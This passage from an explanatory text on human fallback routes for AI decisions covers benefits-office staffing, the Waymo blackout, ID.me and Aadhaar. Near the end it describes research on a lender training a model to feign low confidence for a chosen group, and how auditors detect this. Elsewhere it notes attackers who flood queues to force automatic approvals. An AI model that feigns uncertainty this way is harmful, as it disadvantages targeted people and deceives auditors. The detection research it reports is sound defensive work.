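A medical study from 2025 suggests that experienced people can also lose a skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

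That is a relative fall of about a fifth, although the confidence interval for the absolute fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. It also cannot show whether doctors lost skill or just paid less attention when the software was off. Both possibilities are worrying for a fallback route, because people take over when the model is not there to help.

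The benefits office could reduce this risk by giving caseworkers 20 ordinary claims a day to decide without the model. That would cost 400 units a day, a small part of what the office already spends on errors and reviews. The ordinary claims would also remind caseworkers what a normal claim looks like, which they may forget if they see only strange ones. Ordinary work provides too little practice for situations that almost never happen, such as a claim under an old scheme, so the office needs to rehearse those with invented files.

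### Who else sees the case

When a model passes a case to a person, that person sees any personal information included in the case. The customer may have agreed to let software handle that information without realising that a person would see it too.

In September 2026, Meta tested what it called a "human concierge" for Muse, an AI agent that phones businesses on behalf of its users. Because some businesses hung up when they realised a machine was calling, the test let Muse pass a request to a contractor, who placed the call. The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse* reports that Meta enabled this for half of its employees, who could opt out by joining a group. One employee warned that a single software fault could expose users' private details to the contractors. Another read the transcript of a call about his bill and found that the contractor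 had made a racist reference.

A Meta vice-president admitted that starting without proper disclosures was "a miss" and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now. A spokesperson described the response from employees as "overwhelmingly positive" and promised disclosures before any public release. The human callers did solve the original problem, since some tests suggested they could succeed on 95–98% of calls, while Meta gave only a "lower percentage" for AI. The success rate measures only whether the errand was completed, so a call that books a haircut but reveals the customer's medical appointment still counts as a success.

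Such products have long relied on hidden human help. In *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, the journalist Shivam describes Google's Duplex, which phoned restaurants to book tables. In 2019, a person started about a quarter of its calls and had to step in on 15% of those that AI started, so people took part in roughly 36% of calls. OpenAI's Operator, a later agent that used a web browser, could instead return control to the user when it got stuck. This avoids showing the information to a stranger, but the user has to finish the job.

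A company that uses contractors should tell the user before the handover and let them refuse. It should also send only what the task requires. A contractor booking a haircut needs a name, a time and perhaps a phone number, but not the rest of the user's conversation with the agent. Similarly, a benefits caseworker checking when a job ended rarely needs the claimant's medical records. The office can keep those records one click away, in case the caseworker needs to follow up something unexpected, and log who opens them.

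### A handover note for one claim

Suppose a claimant at the benefits office says she lost her job at a bakery. Her employer's letter gives 14 March as her last shift, but her bank statement shows a payment of 620 from the bakery on 27 March. The model that reads the documents returns "insufficient evidence". Her rent is due on Friday 3 April.

The router could send the caseworker this note:

| Part of the note | What the caseworker reads |
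|---|---|
| Decision needed | Has the claimant's job at the bakery ended? Choose "ended", "not ended" or "can't tell yet". |
| Reason for the handover | The letter and the bank statement may conflict. The model has not answered this question, which is not a sign either way. |
| Evidence | Letter, page 2: last shift on 14 March. Bank statement, page 5: 620 from the bakery on 27 March. |
| What is missing | The final payslip, which should show whether the 620 was wages or holiday pay. |
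| Why it matters | If the job has ended, she has no earnings. If not, she earns 1,720 a month, which is above the limit of 1,650. |
| Time | Please decide by 4 p.m. on Thursday 2 April. Allow 20 minutes, including a phone call. |
| What you may do | Phone the claimant, ask for documents, approve the claim or make a provisional payment of 300. A rejection needs a second caseworker. |
| Privacy | Ask the claimant for the payslip first. If you have to phone the bakery, do not mention her claim. |
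| If nobody decides in time | The system makes the provisional payment and keeps the claim open. |

The note doesn't show the model's confidence score or its answers about her household and savings until the caseworker has recorded an answer. The reason and the missing document come near the top because the caseworker can use them to work out what to do next, while a score of 58% would mostly give the caseworker something to agree with.

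The second caseworker sees the evidence but not the first caseworker's answer. The office prices a wrongful rejection at 1,000 units and a review at 20, so this check pays for itself if it prevents at least one wrongful rejection in every 50 reviews. Approvals need no second check here because a wrongful approval costs only 200.

The caseworker phones the claimant, who sends a photograph of her final payslip an hour later. The payslip lists the 620 as holiday pay. The caseworker chooses "ended", attaches the payslip and approves the claim on Wednesday, two days before the rent is due.

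## Staffing the route and planning for surges

The caseworker could settle the bakery claim before the rent was due only because the claim didn't spend the week in a queue. How long other claims wait depends on how many people staff the route and how evenly the work arrives.

### Why queues grow before staff are fully busy

The benefits office refers 150 claims a day, all from bands C and D. If a review takes 12 minutes on average, a caseworker can do 40 in an eight-hour day, and four caseworkers can do 160. The four would then be busy about 94% of the time. A manager might see an efficient team with room for ten more claims a day.

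But claims arrive unevenly, and some reviews take much longer than 12 minutes. A queue forms whenever several long reviews coincide, and the team can clear it only in its spare time. If 20 extra claims arrive, a team with room for 40 more reviews a day clears them in half a day, while a team with room for only ten more needs two days, and more extra claims may arrive in that time.

The table shows the average wait for a team of four. It uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that claims arrive at random and that review times vary widely around the average.

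| Referrals a day | Share of time the team is busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 120 | 75% | 6 minutes |
| 144 | 90% | 24 minutes |
| 150 | 94% | 42 minutes |
| 156 | 97.5% | 1 hour 53 minutes |

An increase from 80 to 120 referrals adds five minutes to the average wait, while an increase from 150 to 156 adds more than an hour. At 150 referrals, a fifth caseworker would cut the average wait from 42 minutes to about four.

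The better reason to hire a fifth caseworker is to cover for illness, since a 42-minute wait hardly matters for a benefits claim. If one of four caseworkers is away, the others can review only 120 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 30 a day. If one of five is away, the office can still review 160. Caseworkers also need to review 20 ordinary claims a day to stay in practice, which brings the daily total to 170, too many for four people.

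To estimate how many caseworkers it needs, the office can multiply 150 referrals by 12 minutes and divide by the 480 minutes in a working day. This gives 3.75 people with no spare time. To keep them busy only 80% of the time, the office can divide by 0.8, which gives 4.7, rounded up to five people.

### When one event makes many cases doubtful

The formula assumes that claims are referred independently of each other. If they were, the office would receive about 125 to 175 referrals on 19 days out of 20. But a single outside event, such as a change in the law or a broken data feed, can make the model uncertain about hundreds of claims at once.

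Suppose the office introduces a new application form that the model handles badly. For five days, until the office has updated the model, 150 claims a day move from band A to band C. Referrals double to 300 a day. Four caseworkers review 160 of them, so the backlog grows by 140 a day and reaches 700. Once referrals return to normal, the team can review only ten more claims a day than it receives, so clearing the backlog takes 70 working days. With five caseworkers, the backlog reaches 500 and takes ten days to clear.

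The office could instead give the four caseworkers only the 160 claims they can handle each day, made up of all 50 from band D and 110 of the 250 from band C, and let the model decide the other 140. The model would get about 17 of these wrong each day. Caseworkers with a 4% error rate would get between five and six of the same claims wrong, so avoiding a backlog would mean about 11 more wrong decisions a day.

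| Response | Highest backlog | Working days to clear it | Total waiting, in claim-days | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four caseworkers, same threshold | 700 | 70 | 26,250 | 0 |
| Five caseworkers, same threshold | 500 | 10 | 3,750 | 0 |
| Four caseworkers, model decides 140 a day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

The 56 extra errors cause a loss of 22,400 units, but the office saves 14,000 on reviews, so the net loss is 8,400. If seven in ten of the waiting claims are valid and each day of waiting does those claimants 10 units of harm, the 700-claim backlog does them about 184,000 units of harm. With five caseworkers, the waiting still does them about 26,000.

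When a backlog takes 70 working days to clear, claimants face delays for 14 weeks, but the longest wait is about four and a half working days if caseworkers take claims in order of arrival. If they pick out the easy claims first, some of the difficult ones could wait for most of the 14 weeks.

This calculation assumes that the model is wrong on 12% of the new-form claims, its usual error rate in band C. But the model is uncertain because of the form, so the usual rate may not apply. If the true rate is 30%, letting the model decide 140 claims adds about 36 errors a day instead of 11. The office can check by randomly picking 40 of each day's 110 band C reviews and comparing the model's hidden answers with the caseworkers' decisions. About five wrong answers would fit the usual rate, while 12 would suggest a rate closer to 30%.

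### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it can go and waits for a reply, according to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California regulator.

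This worked for about five hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual level, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

Waymo reported in its filing that 829 cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and that there were 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The company says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so 1,593 is not a count of cars waiting for an agent.

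*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The hotline was meant for times when a stopped car got in the way of emergency crews, but the power cut overloaded it at the same time as the agents' queue.

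Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise collision, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). A rough calculation supports him. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer and the requests had arrived evenly over 11 hours, about 11 agents could have handled them. Waymo later said it has about 70 on duty. The requests did not arrive evenly, and agents also served other cities, but the total number of crossings does not explain the backlog by itself.

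*On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests another possible cause. Companies may lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than their agents can handle, and a poor system can cause growing delays. Pictures from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an agent first answers the car at the back of such a line, that car still can't move. Smith, who wrote the piece, was speculating, and Waymo has not published enough to confirm or rule out this explanation.

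Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

This is better than lowering the threshold, because the car receives new evidence. A single dark signal might mean that the cameras have missed a light, but in a known blackout the car should expect dark signals. It may still need to request help when a police officer is directing traffic at a dark junction. Officers directed traffic by hand during the power cut, and Waymo later issued a recall to improve how its cars respond to such directions, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway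 lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

### How many remote agents are enough

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The ratio may have changed since, because a spring recall covered 3,791 cars, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

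The ratio alone doesn't show whether 70 agents are enough, because agents answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously. Suppose each car asks for help once an hour and each answer takes an agent one minute. Then 3,000 cars keep 50 agents busy. If a blackout makes 800 of the cars ask twice an hour, and each of those answers takes three minutes because the junctions are crowded, the fleet needs about 117 agents. To judge the staffing, an outsider would need to know how often cars ask for help and how long agents take to answer, both normally and in an emergency.

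Companies have not published these figures. Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of automated vehicles about their remote staff, and all seven refused to say how often these people step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also found:

- Waymo is the only one of the seven with agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence, not a US one.
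- The average delay in sending a signal one way between car and agent ranges from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit.
- All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, which the report doubts because of the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

The missing request rates matter far more for surge planning than the transmission delays do. Waymo's overseas connection is a tenth of a second slower than its US one, while the stops in its San Francisco figures lasted at least two minutes. It is fair to question whether overseas staff have enough training and local knowledge, but having agents in several places helps when a disaster cuts off one centre.

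In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it forecasts staffing from the number of requests by city and time of day, together with projected trips and mileage. This should work for a busy Friday evening, but it can't predict a substation fire. Interiano (2026) explains in the truck developer Aurora's letter, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, that a truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request goes unanswered.

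Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes the most useful plan for a surge in its letter, which is in the same collection as Interiano's. It monitors how busy its agents are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. The last option is valuable because it reduces new requests, which a company can usually do faster than it can train people. But Zoox doesn't say in the letter how busy agents must be before it acts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would act early enough.

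In a July letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews. The agency called the failure to respond properly at emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", demanded meetings by the end of the month and warned that it would use its enforcement powers. It is also drafting safety guidance and performance standards, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

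Later that month, after more gridlock in San Francisco on the Fourth of July, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is preparing his own bill (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*).

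NHTSA's letter focuses on how vehicles behave and does not set a minimum number of agents or a maximum wait for an answer. San Francisco's request to the state regulator comes closer to addressing staffing. The city wants each company to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet and to test it with local agencies. It also wants data on where cars stop and for how long. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars or a date for increasing its capacity, according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA.

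### Video calls for unemployment benefits

Public benefits had a similar problem during the coronavirus pandemic. Many US states hired ID.me to check the identity of people applying for unemployment benefits. Its software compared an applicant's selfie with a photo ID (Insurance Journal, 2022). When the check failed, the applicant had to video call a staff member.

ID.me's software failed to verify 10–15% of users, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022). In April 2021, the average wait for a video call was more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states where ID.me provided this service. It was almost six hours in Washington state and nearly ten in North Dakota.

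A surge like this can happen even if the software is no less certain than usual. If the benefits office's claims doubled to 2,000 a day and it still referred 15% of them, caseworkers would receive 300 referrals, the same number as with the new form. A manager who monitored only the percentage would see no change. The office therefore needs to plan for the number of referrals on its busiest days as well as the percentage.

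ID.me also removed the option to book an appointment, which it had decided was "hindering efficiency". This may have helped keep its staff busy, but it made applicants wait online for hours, some on borrowed devices or library computers. A callback system would have served people in the same order without making them stay connected.

In New Jersey the average wait was only six minutes. The state had hired a second company to check identities in person, which probably took some of the load. New Jersey may have differed in other ways, such as the number of applicants, so the comparison doesn't prove that the second company explains the shorter wait. Still, a second destination with separate staff is an obvious thing to arrange before a surge.

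ID.me told the US tax agency that month that waits were "about 2 hours as of today". One day's wait can differ from the monthly average, so a buyer should ask for average and longest waits by hour and by state. The company said it regretted the long waits and pointed to the fraud it had helped prevent, according to The Independent's *IRS contractor gets more scrutiny in congressional report*.

### Letting the queue set the threshold

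Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study how a router should respond to a growing queue. Their example is a social network removing harmful posts. In 2023, Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and some 15,000 reviewers. That is about four million posts a month for each reviewer, so people can look at only a tiny share.

The usual method is to have people review posts whose estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng identify two problems with this. First, a type of post with clearly low average harm may still include some very harmful posts, and so deserve more reviews than a borderline type whose posts are all alike. Second, fixed thresholds don't adjust to the queue, so they send too many posts when reviewers are busy and too few when reviewers are free.

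In their model, the software first decides whether each post stays up or comes down. It then calculates the expected loss if nobody reviews that decision. The post joins the review queue only if this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, is greater than the number of posts of the same type already waiting. As more posts of that type wait, the expected loss needed to join the queue rises.

With a weight of 1, the rule gives each band at the benefits office a limit. A band D claim has an expected loss of 30% of 400 units, or 120, so band D claims can join until 120 are waiting. The limit is 48 for band C, 28 for band B and 4 for band A. When the new form arrives, the band C queue fills to 48 and the model decides the other band C claims until places open up. Nobody has to notice the surge or change the threshold. Doubling the weight would double the limits, so the model would make fewer errors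 but waits would be longer.

Lykouris and Weng prove that this approach copes better than sending every post to people, or sending none, when posts can do harm for longer. If that time quadruples, the average extra loss can quadruple under either simple policy, but the guaranteed limit on that loss under their rule only doubles. In simulations, their rule also did much better than methods that ignored the queue.

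They also address a problem that a surge makes worse. Reviewers see only the posts the router sends them, so the system learns little about the types of post it handles alone. Their learning version reserves a priority place for a post whose review would improve future decisions, but holds only one such post at a time so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' time.

The benefits office would have to adapt the rule, which assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and sets no deadline for deciding an individual claim. Reviewers take the next case from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how hard that type is to review, so if band C stays at 48, a claim in a band B queue of 28 might never be reviewed. A delayed post also has a provisional decision from the software, but a claimant waiting for a caseworker may have no money at all.

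### A surge plan

A simple written plan gives the office much of the same benefit. It should start with an alert when referrals reach 110 in half a day. The office normally refers about 75 claims in that time, and 110 would almost never happen by chance. With the new form, the count would pass 110 before noon on the first day. The person on duty should have the authority to start the plan without calling a meeting. In San Francisco, the mayor had to contact Waymo's executives himself, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

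The plan then needs an order of priority. Claims that must go to a person, such as those on the bypass list, and claims with an urgent deadline keep their places however long the queue is. The office should rank the rest by how many errors each minute of review prevents. Reviewing 100 claims prevents about 26 errors in band D and eight in band C, so band D comes first unless its reviews take more than three times as long as band C's.

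The temporary threshold determines which of the remaining claims the model may settle. The office could let the model only approve claims and send those it would reject to caseworkers. If the model would reject 28 of the 140 extra claims each day, caseworkers would have a backlog of 140 claims after five days and could clear it in 14 days. The threshold should expire on a fixed date, since a busy office may forget to change it back.

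Claims that still wait too long need a default outcome. The office could make a provisional payment after five working days and keep the claim open, as it does when nobody acts on a handover note in time.

Finally, a stop rule sets when the office should remove the cause of the surge instead of managing it. The office might go back to the old form if the backlog passes 320 claims (two days' work) or if the checks show that the model is wrong on more than 20% of the new-form claims. Without other measures, the backlog would pass 320 on the third day.

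A robotaxi company should stop new trips earlier, because getting cars off the road also takes time and agents. San Francisco received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Waymo reasonably let passengers finish their trips, but it would have had fewer cars to bring in if it had stopped new trips when the requests first rose. Law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author want regulators to make companies rehearse such emergencies in simulations, according to Smart Cities Dive.

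The plan should also allow for an attacker who submits large numbers of doubtful claims to delay everyone else's. An attacker who knows that the office approves more claims automatically when the queue is full could also flood it to get a false claim paid. The office should therefore apply the temporary threshold only when it knows what caused the surge, and only to the claims affected by that cause. If it can't find a cause, it should keep the normal threshold, hold the doubtful claims and reserve some places for urgent ones.

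Limiting how many claims one source can submit also helps, but it can block honest people. A charity that helps 60 claimants a week, or a library whose visitors share a few computers, may look like an attacker. The office should give these organizations a separate limit in advance and have a caseworker check any unusual batch before the system rejects it.

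## Who is sent down the route and what it costs them

Limits on bulk submissions can block honest people, and a confidence threshold can delay many more. Suppose that 800 of the benefits office's 1,000 daily claimants have their own bank account and 200 share one with a relative. The model counts money paid into the account as the claimant's income, so a relative's wages lower its confidence. Of the 150 claims it refers each day, 90 come from people with their own account (11% of that group) and 60 from people who share one (30%).

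If a review takes three days, referral adds an average of about 0.3 days to the wait in the first group and 0.9 days in the second. In the second group, 140 people get an immediate answer and 60 wait three days. The average would be the same if 18 people waited ten days and the rest had no wait, so the office should look at the referral rate and the length of the wait separately.

Referral can still benefit a claimant. The office counts a three-day wait as 30 units of harm to someone with a valid claim, and a wrongful rejection as 1,000. A review is therefore worth the wait if it cuts the chance of a wrongful rejection by more than three percentage points. If the wait is ten days, the review has to cut that chance by more than ten points.

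### Why confidence differs between groups

One reason is a shortage of examples. If half of a group's past claims were valid, a sample of 400 files would estimate that share to within about five percentage points, and a sample of 100 to within about ten. If a method measures uncertainty by training several models, their predictions will usually differ more for the smaller group.

Poor records have a similar effect. A joint bank statement may not show which account holder earned which wages, however many joint statements the model was trained on. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of loan applicants whose credit histories are incomplete because of past discrimination.

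A model can be well calibrated across the whole population and badly calibrated for one group. If it is right on 96% of one group's claims but its confidence scores for them are only 85%, a 95% threshold will needlessly send those people to a queue. Recalibration can correct this if the office has enough checked claims from that group.

The opposite fault is more dangerous. A model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions about a group on which it performs poorly, and those predictions then pass the threshold instead of being sent to a person or a rule.

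### How abstaining can widen the gap

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this problem in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. The benefits office's figures show how it can happen.

| Claimants | Errors if the model decides every claim | Claims referred | Errors on the claims the model keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account | 24.5 of 800 (3.1%) | 90 | 1.5 of 710 (0.2%) |
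| Shared account | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 | 16 of 140 (11.4%) |
| All | 44.5 of 1,000 (4.45%) | 150 | 17.5 of 850 (2.1%) |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, but the rate for people with shared accounts rises. The model refers joint statements when its confidence is low, though it would have judged most of them correctly. When a relative's large salary arrives every month, its confidence is high and it rejects the claim without referring it.

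Jones and colleagues compare models with a benchmark that removes as many right answers and as many wrong answers as the model does, but picks them without regard to group. The benchmark would cut the error rate for shared accounts at the office to about 4.8%. In their experiments, the models did substantially worse than the benchmark for the group with the lowest accuracy.

In one test, the model judged how two sentences were logically related. When it answered only half the questions, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In another test, on hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

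In the X-ray test, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, and such models can learn to detect the tube instead. They then do badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have had any treatment. When the model abstained more often, its accuracy for this group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern by giving each answer a margin, which is the model's confidence, made positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with margins closest to zero. For a broad class of symmetrical distributions, they prove that accuracy keeps rising as the model abstains more if it was initially right at least half of the time, and keeps falling otherwise. The office's shared accounts don't fit this rule because their margins aren't symmetrical.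 The model gets 90% of them right, but it makes many of its errors with too much confidence for the threshold to remove them.

### Whether to hide or flag an uncertain prediction

Sargeant and colleagues consider settings where a person makes every decision with a model's help. If the organisation hides uncertain predictions, some people get a decision informed by the model and others get one from an unaided official. They weigh an alternative called "selective friction", in which the official always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain.

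They worked through two hypothetical cases, one on consumer credit and one on the risk of reoffending, and ran no experiment. In the credit case, they worry most that the flag will appear when the model leans towards granting a loan, and the lender will refuse it. A prejudiced lender could use the flag as an excuse. They cite research suggesting that most human overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already do well.

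They nevertheless think flagging is easier to defend under UK law. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a slower and less consistent process is such a disadvantage. An organisation that hides predictions would have to explain why it didn't recalibrate the model, use different thresholds or show a flag instead.

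A British benefits office could face this claim if most of the people with shared accounts were women. As a public body, it would also have to consider equality before buying the model. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased, and the court did not require proof that it was.

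UK data protection law may instead push organisations to add a human reviewer, even one who contributes little. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, they can make most decisions entirely by machine if they provide certain safeguards, including a way to contest the decision. Those safeguards don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved.

The legal case for flags is reasonable, but flags may lead to worse decisions. In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people judged deferred photographs less accurately when they saw the model's guess. One compromise is to show the flagged prediction only after the official has recorded a first answer. Flags would not put everyone at the benefits office through the same process anyway, because the model settles most claims without a caseworker.

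### Eye clinics in Thailand

An image-quality check can burden patients because of the clinic they attend. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied Google's screening software for diabetic eye disease by observing and interviewing nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The software set a minimum photo quality, which clinics with limited resources struggled to meet. Patients whose photos failed needed a further referral, even if their eyes were healthy.

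In the old process, nurses assessed the photographs before sending them to an eye specialist, and Beede and colleagues found that the nurses varied in their ability to read them. The software could reduce that variation but introduce new variation that depends on the room and the camera.

Suppose two clinics each screen 200 patients a month and refer anyone who has no usable photograph. The first clinic has a dark room and a good camera, and it refers 5% of its patients, or 10 people. The second refers 25%, or 50 people. If one in ten patients has disease that needs a specialist, about 45 of those 50 may lose a day's wages on an unnecessary trip.

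A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reports that 31.5% of 7,651 patients received a referral. That figure combines eye disease, poor vision and ungradable photographs, so it doesn't show how many patients had to travel only because their photograph was ungradable. A screening programme should count these patients separately for each clinic. Dimming the lights may prevent many ungradable photographs. A specialist could also review a rejected photograph remotely before anyone asks the patient to travel.

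### Food rations in India

In the Indian state of Jharkhand, some people had no fallback route when their identity check failed. Poor households there can buy heavily subsidised grain from government-run ration shops. The state began requiring them to link their ration card to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and to scan a fingerprint at each purchase. This check needs a fallback route for the same reason a model does, even though it makes no prediction about the person.

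At a public hearing covered by Scroll.in, people described checks that failed because of poor connections, server faults or wrongly linked numbers, or with unexplained messages such as "invalid". A local supply official agreed that people had lost food they were legally entitled to, but he saw no way around his instructions, which did not allow rations without a successful check.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) provide the best evidence of the scale in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. They worked with the state to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts introduced the checks, and surveyed a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries.

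| Outcome | Effect of the fingerprint requirement |
|---|---|
| Households that got nothing in a given month | Up 2.4 percentage points |
| The same, among households with unlinked cards | Up 10 percentage points |
| Cost to a household of collecting its rations | Up 17% |
| Grain and other goods lost to corruption | No substantial change on average |

The 2.4-point increase represents nearly 300,000 people, although it is significant only at the 10% level. The harm fell mainly on the 23% of households that had not linked their cards beforehand, and these households tended to be poorer and less educated. Muralidharan and colleagues blame the lack of an "effective manual override option". The effects were no worse in areas with weak connections, contrary to what some people had feared.

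Surveys by critics give higher figures. Ideas for India's *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude* cites a study of about 1,000 households in 32 Jharkhand villages, in which exclusion reached 20% where the checks were compulsory. That figure includes many people who would probably have gone without anyway. In the randomised study, about 15% of beneficiaries got nothing in a given month even without the checks, and the checks added 2.4 points, which brings the total close to the critics' figure.

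The economists Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi describe the biometric checks as "pain without gain" in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. They say widows, elderly people and manual workers suffered most. Fingerprints can be hard to read after years of manual work. Singh and Chhatre (2019) report in *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* that 2.5% of ration cards in the state failed the check in December 2017, with a rate of about 5% in the two worst districts. Mismatched biometrics caused 92% of the failures across the state.

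India's government defends the requirement by pointing to lower welfare spending, which it attributes to less fraud. The agency that runs Aadhaar says that it only provides a platform and that ministries are responsible for how they use it. In 2018 the Supreme Court let the government keep the requirement and found no substantial evidence of exclusion, according to The Wire's *In Jharkhand’s Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable*. But Muralidharan and colleagues note that the court also told governments to provide overrides.

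Lower spending is weak evidence of less fraud, because spending also falls when eligible people get less food. Jharkhand later used the fingerprint records to cut deliveries to shops that should still have had grain in stock. Where the checks had run longest, the value of deliveries initially fell by 37%, and about a third of that reduction came from what households received. Drèze and his co-authors dispute the finding that this second reform reduced corruption, while *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by Muralidharan and his co-authors, defends it.

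Both sides agree that the checks excluded people. Andhra Pradesh had earlier introduced biometric payments in other welfare programmes over several years, with ample manual overrides, and corruption fell without harm to beneficiaries. The programmes differed, so the overrides may not fully explain the better outcome. Still, the comparison undermines the argument that a state must remove overrides to reduce fraud. In separate policy advice, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend fallback options that work offline.

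### Pretending to be uncertain

Drèze also told The Wire that a few ration dealers pretended a fingerprint check had failed when it had worked. A customer who believes this may go home without food, and the dealer can keep the grain.

An institution could do something similar with a model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but fears a discrimination case. The lender marks these applicants as "uncertain" and sends them into a review so slow or demanding that many give up. Its records then show fewer rejections.

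They showed that a lender can build this into the model. During training, their method rewards the model for giving the right answer with low confidence on a chosen group. With two possible answers and the setting they used for loans, the target is 60% confidence in the right answer, which falls below any strict threshold. One test singled out people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's accuracy on this group stayed at about 94%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

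The trick spoils calibration, because the altered model's answers given with 60% confidence are right far more than 60% of the time. An auditor can detect this by running the model on cases with known answers, sorting them by confidence, and looking for a range of confidence where accuracy is too far from what the model reported.

A lender may refuse to reveal its model, or may invent the confidence figures it gives the auditor. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender commits to one model, then proves that the figures came from that model and that the error in every band is within the auditor's limit.

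The proof took about 0.4 seconds per case for the small loan model. It would take an estimated 333 seconds per image for a larger model that predicts age from photographs, or almost four days for 1,000 images. The check can also fail to detect the trick if the auditor's cases include too few people from the targeted group. If it finds poor calibration, the cause may be an innocent mistake, so the result is a reason to investigate further.

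Rabanser and colleagues test whether the model's confidence is genuine, but a dishonest lender has simpler ways to put some applicants at a disadvantage. It could set a stricter threshold for them or understaff the team that reviews them, and the model would still pass the test. An auditor should therefore also follow a sample of referred applicants and record how many gave up and how long the others waited for a decision. If the lender opens its files, the auditor can compare the model's withheld answers with the final decisions without using cryptography.

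### Reducing the burden

The benefits office could start with faster reviews. If a review took one day instead of three, the difference in average added wait between the two groups would fall from about 0.56 days to 0.19. The office wouldn't need to know who belongs to which group, and everyone it refers would benefit. But faster reviews wouldn't help the 16 people with shared accounts whose claims the model decides wrongly instead of referring.

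Better data could help those people. For example, the office could ask on the form whose wages appear on a joint statement. It could also change how it trains the model. Jones and colleagues tried a method that minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires people's group labels during training but not when the model decides a new case.

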